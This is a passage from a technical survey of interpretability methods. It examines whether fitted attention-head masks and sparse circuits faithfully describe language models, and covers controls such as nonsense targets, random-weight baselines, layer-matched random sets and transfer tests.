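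The score names are also misleading. Ren and colleagues define the sufficient score as a measure of how well a head reproduces the behaviour on its own, but no fit isolates a single head. A head that does nothing has a gate near 0.98 under retention pressure, so it would be scored as almost perfectly "sufficient".

A head that CHG would call interfering for correct answers has two gates near 0, so it comes last when heads are ranked by their larger gate. CoCHI will hardly ever remove it based on that ranking, so CoCHI's results don't show whether removing CHG's interfering heads improves calibration.

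We can compare labels from different papers only after translating them back into the two gates and the quantity in the loss. Nam and colleagues call a head whose gate closes in both fits "interfering", Ren and colleagues call it "irrelevant", and Nguyen, Xu and colleagues call it "abstention-promoting" in their study of unanswerable questions.

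## Whether a fitted mask describes the original model

A fitted mask identifies heads that can produce a behaviour when the other heads, selected through gradient descent, are closed. The intact model has every head open and may produce the behaviour differently. Suppose head A adds 2 to the right answer's logit, a later head B subtracts whatever A added, and head C adds 2 of its own. In the intact model, A and B cancel, so the net increase of 2 comes from C. A mask that leaves only A open gives the same increase because B is closed, even though the intact model doesn't produce the behaviour this way.

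Closing many heads also removes hundreds of outputs from the residual stream, which gives later layers an input they never received in training. These layers may respond in ways that never occur in the intact model, for example through spoofing by a replacement value.

One argument that a fitted mask describes the original model is that one number per head leaves little room to build new behaviour. Experimenters can also test a mask after fitting it.

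### How much freedom the gates allow

Rounding $n$ gates to 0 or 1 gives at most $2^n$ different models, which limits how far a mask can overfit. Suppose an experimenter fits a mask on $m$ independent prompts. With 95% probability, its error rate on new prompts of the same kind exceeds its error rate on the fitting prompts by at most

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{n \ln 2 + \ln 20}{2m}}$$

This standard bound comes from applying Hoeffding's inequality to every possible mask at once. For the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B and 50,000 prompts, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.08, or eight percentage points. For 40 prompts it is about 3, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1. Real masks may generalise much better than this, but the reply is clearly stronger for masks fitted to large datasets than for those fitted to a few dozen questions.

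The bound applies only to memorisation. A mask that keeps head A would pass a test on a million new prompts and still misdescribe the original model. Ruling out this error requires tests that involve the intact model.

### Sparse models and a test in both directions

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tested fitted masks for sufficiency and necessity. They trained transformers on Python code and forced most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections and a circuit could be small enough to read.

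They wrote 20 tasks with two possible next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they fitted a mask over nodes, which are much smaller than heads. A node is one neuron, one entry of a head's query, key or value vector, or one entry that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Each gate was exactly 0 or 1, and closing a node replaced its value with its average over the training text. They fitted the gates using a straight-through gradient and a loss that combined the task loss with the number of open nodes.

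The aim was to find the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token. At the same task loss, circuits in the sparse models had roughly a sixteenth as many connections as circuits in dense models that predicted general text equally well. The circuit for closing strings had 12 nodes and 9 connections.

Mean-ablating everything outside each circuit preserved task performance, so the circuits were sufficient. Mean-ablating only each circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were also necessary. The mask that keeps head A would fail this necessity test, because removing A from the intact model changes nothing. A head that the model uses but can replace would also fail, so failing the test doesn't prove that the mechanism is false.

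One circuit also predicted a mistake. It determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all earlier tokens. A long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The complete model did make this mistake on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence that the circuit describes the complete model than a good task score would be, because nothing in the fit rewarded the mistake.

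Gao and colleagues describe their circuits as not fully faithful. A stricter test replaces unused nodes with randomly drawn values instead of averages, and early results suggested that this test is much harder to pass. After pruning, they also fitted a scale and shift for the final logits, but were unsure whether this is justified in general. They had a good reason to prefer averages to patching between paired prompts. In one task, both prompts of a pair contain the same variable name, so a circuit found by patching can omit the step that copies the name.

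### Masks that invent a mechanism

The best evidence for the objection comes from a replication of this work, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026), which fitted masks to small two-layer models trained on simple stories. It set closed nodes to zero rather than to an average because zeros usually gave smaller circuits.

A small circuit with a low loss does not show that the original model contained the mechanism. In one task, the model normally continues "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" and uses "she" after a female name. Drori changed the targets to nonsense, with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. There is no reason to expect that the intact model had learned this rule, yet a mask with about 30 open nodes reached more than 95% accuracy on it. The ordinary task took about 10 nodes at a similar loss. The larger circuit for the nonsense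 task is some reassurance, but 30 nodes is still very few.

Individual nodes also changed roles. In a circuit for another task, one node responded to male names in the intact model but to female names after pruning. In the pronoun circuit, a head attended equally to all tokens, whereas in the intact model it attended mainly to the name, so the circuit left out a step that the model performs.

Another experiment used prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun should match the first name. Every prompt in the fitting set had one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that did not match the second name. The two rules give different pronouns only when both names have the same gender. On such prompts, the intact model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81.

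Drori ran the fit 100 times with different seeds, and 77 runs reached the required loss. Many of the resulting circuits assigned the right pronoun near-zero probability when the names had the same gender, because they had implemented a rule that the model doesn't use. Testing on more held-out prompts of the original kind would not have revealed this mismatch. A useful held-out set has to include prompts on which the plausible mechanisms produce different outputs.

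Part of the problem comes from amplification by the final normalisation, which also accounts for some self-repair. This amplification lets a few nodes produce an answer that takes many nodes in the intact model. When Drori fixed the normalisation at the intact model's values, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better to same-gender prompts in one model but worse in a smaller one, so amplification doesn't explain the whole problem.

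In a comment on Drori's post, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition gives another reason: a fit can choose which components to remove so that their effects cancel in exactly the way the task needs. The proposed remedy is to let an adversary turn closed components back on. For a set $S$ of open components in a model $M$, the test looks for the worst case:

$$\max_{T \subseteq M \setminus S} \; \mathcal{L}(S \cup T)$$

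In the three-head example, the mask that keeps A fails when the adversary reopens B, while the mask that keeps C passes because reopening A, B or both never lowers the lead below 2. According to the comment, the adversary should also have to choose one combination for a whole batch of prompts, since otherwise it could exploit noise in single prompts. For a mask from causal head gating (CHG), the adversary could also reopen heads that interfere with the task, so the worst case should be judged against the intact model's score, which already includes the harm those heads do.

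These experiments show that the objection can be correct, but it is less clear how far they apply to masks over whole heads. Drori's masks had tens of thousands of gates for two-layer models, and could close part of a head and so change how it computes its attention. A CHG gate can only strengthen or weaken what a head writes, although closing early heads does change what later heads read. The objection may still apply to CHG, because it replaces outputs with approximately zero, rewards a target text and gives different labels with different seeds. The contrastive masks disabled one prompt format on a task left out of the fit, which is evidence against pure memorisation but doesn't show that the gated model works like the original.

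### Fitting masks to untrained networks

A good score is weak evidence of what training put into the model if a mask can also extract the answer from random weights. In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao and colleagues gated BERT's neurons. As their main control, they reset the model's layers to random values, with or without resetting the word embeddings, and fitted new masks. The table gives the scores as percentages.

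| Task | Trained model | Layers reset | Layers and embeddings reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Dependency parsing | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Named entities | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |

Part-of-speech tagging barely passes the control. Most words have a usual part of speech, so the embeddings provide much of the information needed even when the layers above them are random. Parsing depends more on context, and resetting the layers lowered the score by 33 points, though the random layers were still quite useful.

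Those scores don't come from the mask alone, because Cao and colleagues trained a classifier on top of the network at the same time. When Conmy and colleagues adapted the method for circuit search, they dropped the classifier and fitted only the mask. CHG doesn't train a classifier either, which removes one way the task could be learned from scratch during fitting.

Cao and colleagues also reduced the number of gates to 72, one for each weight matrix, and tagging and parsing accuracy in the trained model stayed high. This supports the reply that a small mask can reveal an ability it lacks the capacity to build. In the trained model, the surviving weights were in the lowest layers for tagging, higher for parsing and highest for named entities, whereas in the reset model they were spread evenly over the layers.

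A random-weight control would be too easy to pass for a head mask on a text-generation task, since a language model with random layers will produce meaningless text whatever its gates are. Drori's nonsense targets are a harder test because all the useful parts of the trained model remain available. An experimenter could run CHG with the answers to two types of question swapped. If the gated model learned the swapped answers, a high score on the correct answers would be weak evidence that the mechanism existed in the original model.

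Fitting the mask to the intact model's outputs would exclude the nonsense task, because the intact model does not give those answers. It would not exclude the wrong pronoun rule if every fitting prompt had one male and one female name, because the right and wrong rules produce similar outputs on those prompts. But output matching needs no answer key, so it is easy to add ordinary text or prompts on which the two rules give different outputs.

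### Random sets from the same layers

A selected set of heads should also matter more than random sets with the same number of heads in each layer, which can be made by shuffling the mask's gates within each layer. Otherwise, the mask may reflect only how many heads each layer needs. *Rare Gems* (2022) reports that randomly shuffling one pruning method's masks reduced an image classifier's accuracy only slightly, so the method had probably found a good proportion of weights to keep in each layer, rather than which particular weights to keep.

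Kadir and Sonntag (2026) showed in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* how much these controls can change a conclusion. They studied heads in Qwen3-VL-8B that attend to the part of an image a question is about. They ranked heads by their attention to that region, using 12 variants of the score, and took the top 100 from each ranking. The variants differed in question wording, images, and the token positions whose attention they counted.

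To test necessity, the researchers stopped the selected heads from attending to the image and measured the fall in the right answer's probability, then subtracted the fall on an unrelated image. The difference was 0.116 and 0.126 for the two best variants, and averaged close to zero for 250 random sets matched by layer. The selected sets scored 17 to 19 standard deviations above the random ones. The 100 heads that attended most to images in general scored −0.002, so image attention alone doesn't explain the effect.

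A steering test gave the opposite result. Kadir and Sonntag forced the heads to attend either to the picture with the right answer or to a wrong one, and compared the right answer's probability under each. One of the two sets that had passed the necessity test scored 0.148, while its random sets averaged 0.147. None of the 12 selected sets steered significantly better than its controls. Single random sets from the same layers scored anywhere from −0.34 to 0.84, so comparing a selected set with only one random set, as earlier studies had done, can lead to almost any conclusion. Kadir and Sonntag used a very strong intervention, and a pilot at lower strength suggested that some selected sets may do better than random sets at that strength.

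The number of random sets also limits how strong the evidence can be. If $b$ of $R$ random sets do at least as well as the selected one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{R+1}$$

With 20 random sets, the lowest possible p-value is 0.048. Correcting for 12 comparisons multiplies this by 12, so no result could be significant. With 250 sets, the lowest possible p-value is 0.004, which becomes 0.048 after the correction.

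A repeatable ranking of heads still needs this control, because it can depend heavily on a choice the researcher made in advance. Rankings from two halves of the same data shared 96 to 99 of their top 100 heads, but changing which token positions counted reduced the median overlap to 49.

### Heads that matter but don't carry the computation

Even if a set of heads passes all these tests and the intact model needs it, this evidence supports only limited conclusions about what the heads do. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested what the usual evidence can establish in three instruction-tuned models (Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B). Quirke identified the heads by ablation instead of a fitted mask, but a mask's facilitating label is similar evidence that the behaviour suffers without the head.

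The prompts covered arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates and clock times, with 25 questions of each type. Quirke tested four properties:

- **Necessity:** zeroing the heads lowers the right answer's log-probability, and does so more for one type of question than for the others.
- **Readable information:** a simple classifier can tell from the heads' outputs what type of question the prompt contains.
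- **Same-prompt repair:** after ablation, restoring the heads' original outputs undoes the damage.
- **Transfer:** moving the heads' outputs from a prompt that asks for one operation into a prompt that asks for another makes the model perform the first operation.

The ablation search covered the five types of question and a factual control in each model, 18 combinations in all. In 13 of them, it found a set of five heads with a clearly selective effect. Classifiers identified the question type from such sets with 76% to 93% accuracy.

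Clock-time questions looked like a promising case for transfer in Qwen. Removing five heads lowered the right answer's log-probability by 1.875 nats on these questions and by at most 0.486 on other types. The leading head was in the model's first layer. Restoring its output over the prompt reversed 82% of the damage from removing it, while restoring it over the answer reversed only 6%. The head therefore has its effect mainly before the model begins to answer, which is where one would expect a signal such as "add these times".

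Quirke then moved the head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The patch brought over the general content of the source prompt, not the instruction to add. The log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 when the source prompt asked for the same operation as the target. Unrelated wrong answers also became more likely.

The table shows the eight cases in which restoring a head or set of heads over the prompt repaired most of the damage. The last column gives the change in the source answer's log-probability after transfer.

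| Model and questions | Heads | Damage repaired | Effect of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | Layer 0, head 0 | 0.82 | +1.209, but +1.338 in the control |
| Llama, digits | Layer 0, head 5 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison | Layer 8, head 11 | 0.95 | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparison | Layer 6, head 4 | 1.04 | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | Layer 25, head 12 | 1.02 | +0.001 |
| Mistral, dates | Top five | 0.98 | −0.006 |
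| Mistral, comparison | Layer 8, head 1 | 0.95 | No more than in controls |
| Mistral, comparison | Top five | 0.83 | No more than in controls |

None of the eight transferred the operation. Necessity alone is weak evidence of a head's role. Another head, the most important for Qwen's arithmetic, had nearly all its effect while the model was producing the answer. In a larger set of prompts, removing the top heads reduced exact answers by 9.2 percentage points on arithmetic and by up to 10 points on other questions, so the effect wasn't specific to arithmetic.

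A failure to transfer is informative only if the method can detect transfer when it exists. Quirke checked this in two ways. In Qwen, adding a vector already known to encode a task raised success from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt left the task open. The same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly called for the opposite, which is closer to the main experiment. The second check used a tiny transformer trained to add and subtract, with three random seeds. With one seed, the model formed a compact signal for the operation, and changing this signal switched the operation in 94% of cases, compared with 33% for the strongest random control. The models trained with the other two seeds formed no such signal, so they couldn't serve as checks.

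Both checks intervened on the residual stream, not on a head's output. They show that the general approach can work, but not that it would have detected an operation stored in the tested heads. In another Qwen experiment, Quirke changed a readable "plus or minus" direction in the residual stream while the model solved problems such as $(a \pm b) \times c$. The model gave the answer for the other operation in 0 of 32 attempts each way, for a 95% upper bound of 10.9%. One of the two changes had so little effect on the model that its zero is weak evidence.

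The full transfer test, with all its controls, covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type, and at most five heads at a time. Patching so few heads may fail if others still carry the original operation, as Sen Sharma and colleagues found with single heads. Their fitted mask moved a selection criterion between prompts by patching 79 heads together. So some groups of heads carry a reusable instruction, but Quirke's results show that necessity, readable information and repair aren't enough to identify them.

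### Directions inside heads, and computations across them

A head may also be the wrong unit. If it does several jobs, one gate must keep or remove all of them together. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, put gates inside the heads of GPT-2 small. They used singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts, each of which reads one direction of its input and writes one direction of its output:

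$$W = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top} \quad\longrightarrow\quad \tilde W = \sum_k m_k\, \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}$$

Each $m_k$ is a gate between 0 and 1. Every head has 64 gates for the matrix that determines its attention and 65 for the matrix that determines its output. Closing an output gate replaces the signal it controls with the signal from a corrupted prompt. The MLPs also have gates.

The mask was fitted to match the intact model's output distribution, with a penalty on the sum of the gates. "Exact match" in the table is presumably the share of prompts on which the masked and intact models make the same top prediction.

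| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence | Exact match | Accuracy, masked and intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 8.7% | 0.21 | 77% | 70% and 79% |
| Year comparison | 4.8% | 0.23 | 33% | – |
| Gendered pronoun | 3.2% | 0.13 | 86% | 75% and 77% |

The low exact match on year comparison shows that fitting a mask to match the intact model's outputs brings the masked model closer to the intact one but doesn't guarantee the same answers. Many years are valid continuations in this task, so a small shift in probability can change which year is most likely.

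Ahmad, Joshi and Modi found several directions that appear to have different roles in head 6 of layer 9, one of the name movers. One direction separates names from actions, with average activations of 3.52 for names and −4.44 for words such as "went". Another responds to names in general, and a third responds almost only to the first token. A single gate on the head would scale all of these directions equally.

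With finer gates, the attention heads alone have 18,576 gates instead of 144, which weakens the argument that a mask has little capacity to build new behaviour. The paper also assigns roles to the directions mostly by examining activations, and it does not establish how much each direction contributes causally. A mask over directions therefore needs controls such as nonsense targets and held-out prompts even more than a head mask does.

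Single weights can be interpretable, though they seldom are in ordinary models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests explanations of a weight by how much of its ablation effect they account for. In a sparse model from Drori's work, 9.6% of nonzero weights passed, compared with 1.5% in a dense one and 0.4% in Pythia-70M.

A computation can also extend over several heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) split each weight matrix of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into simple parts that could span all the heads of a layer. Training required the model to work with only a few parts on any given input, even when an adversary chose which of the unneeded parts to remove. The training therefore included the test proposed in the comment on Drori's post.

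One head in layer 1 put about 60% of its attention on the previous token, so a researcher would normally call it the previous-token head. In the decomposition, however, a single part of the query matrix and a single part of the key matrix together directed attention to recent tokens in most of the layer's heads. Removing that query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had it, while removing any other query part made no visible difference.

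Bushnaq and colleagues found weak evidence that the heads read mostly different information from the previous token and wrote it to different parts of the residual stream, rather than simply duplicating one another. The supposed previous-token head also had other functions, including attending to earlier punctuation. Closing its gate would therefore stop only some of the layer's previous-token behaviour, and would disrupt other behaviour too. If CHG labelled this head facilitating, the label wouldn't show which of its functions the task needs, or that the same query part directs attention in the neighbouring heads.
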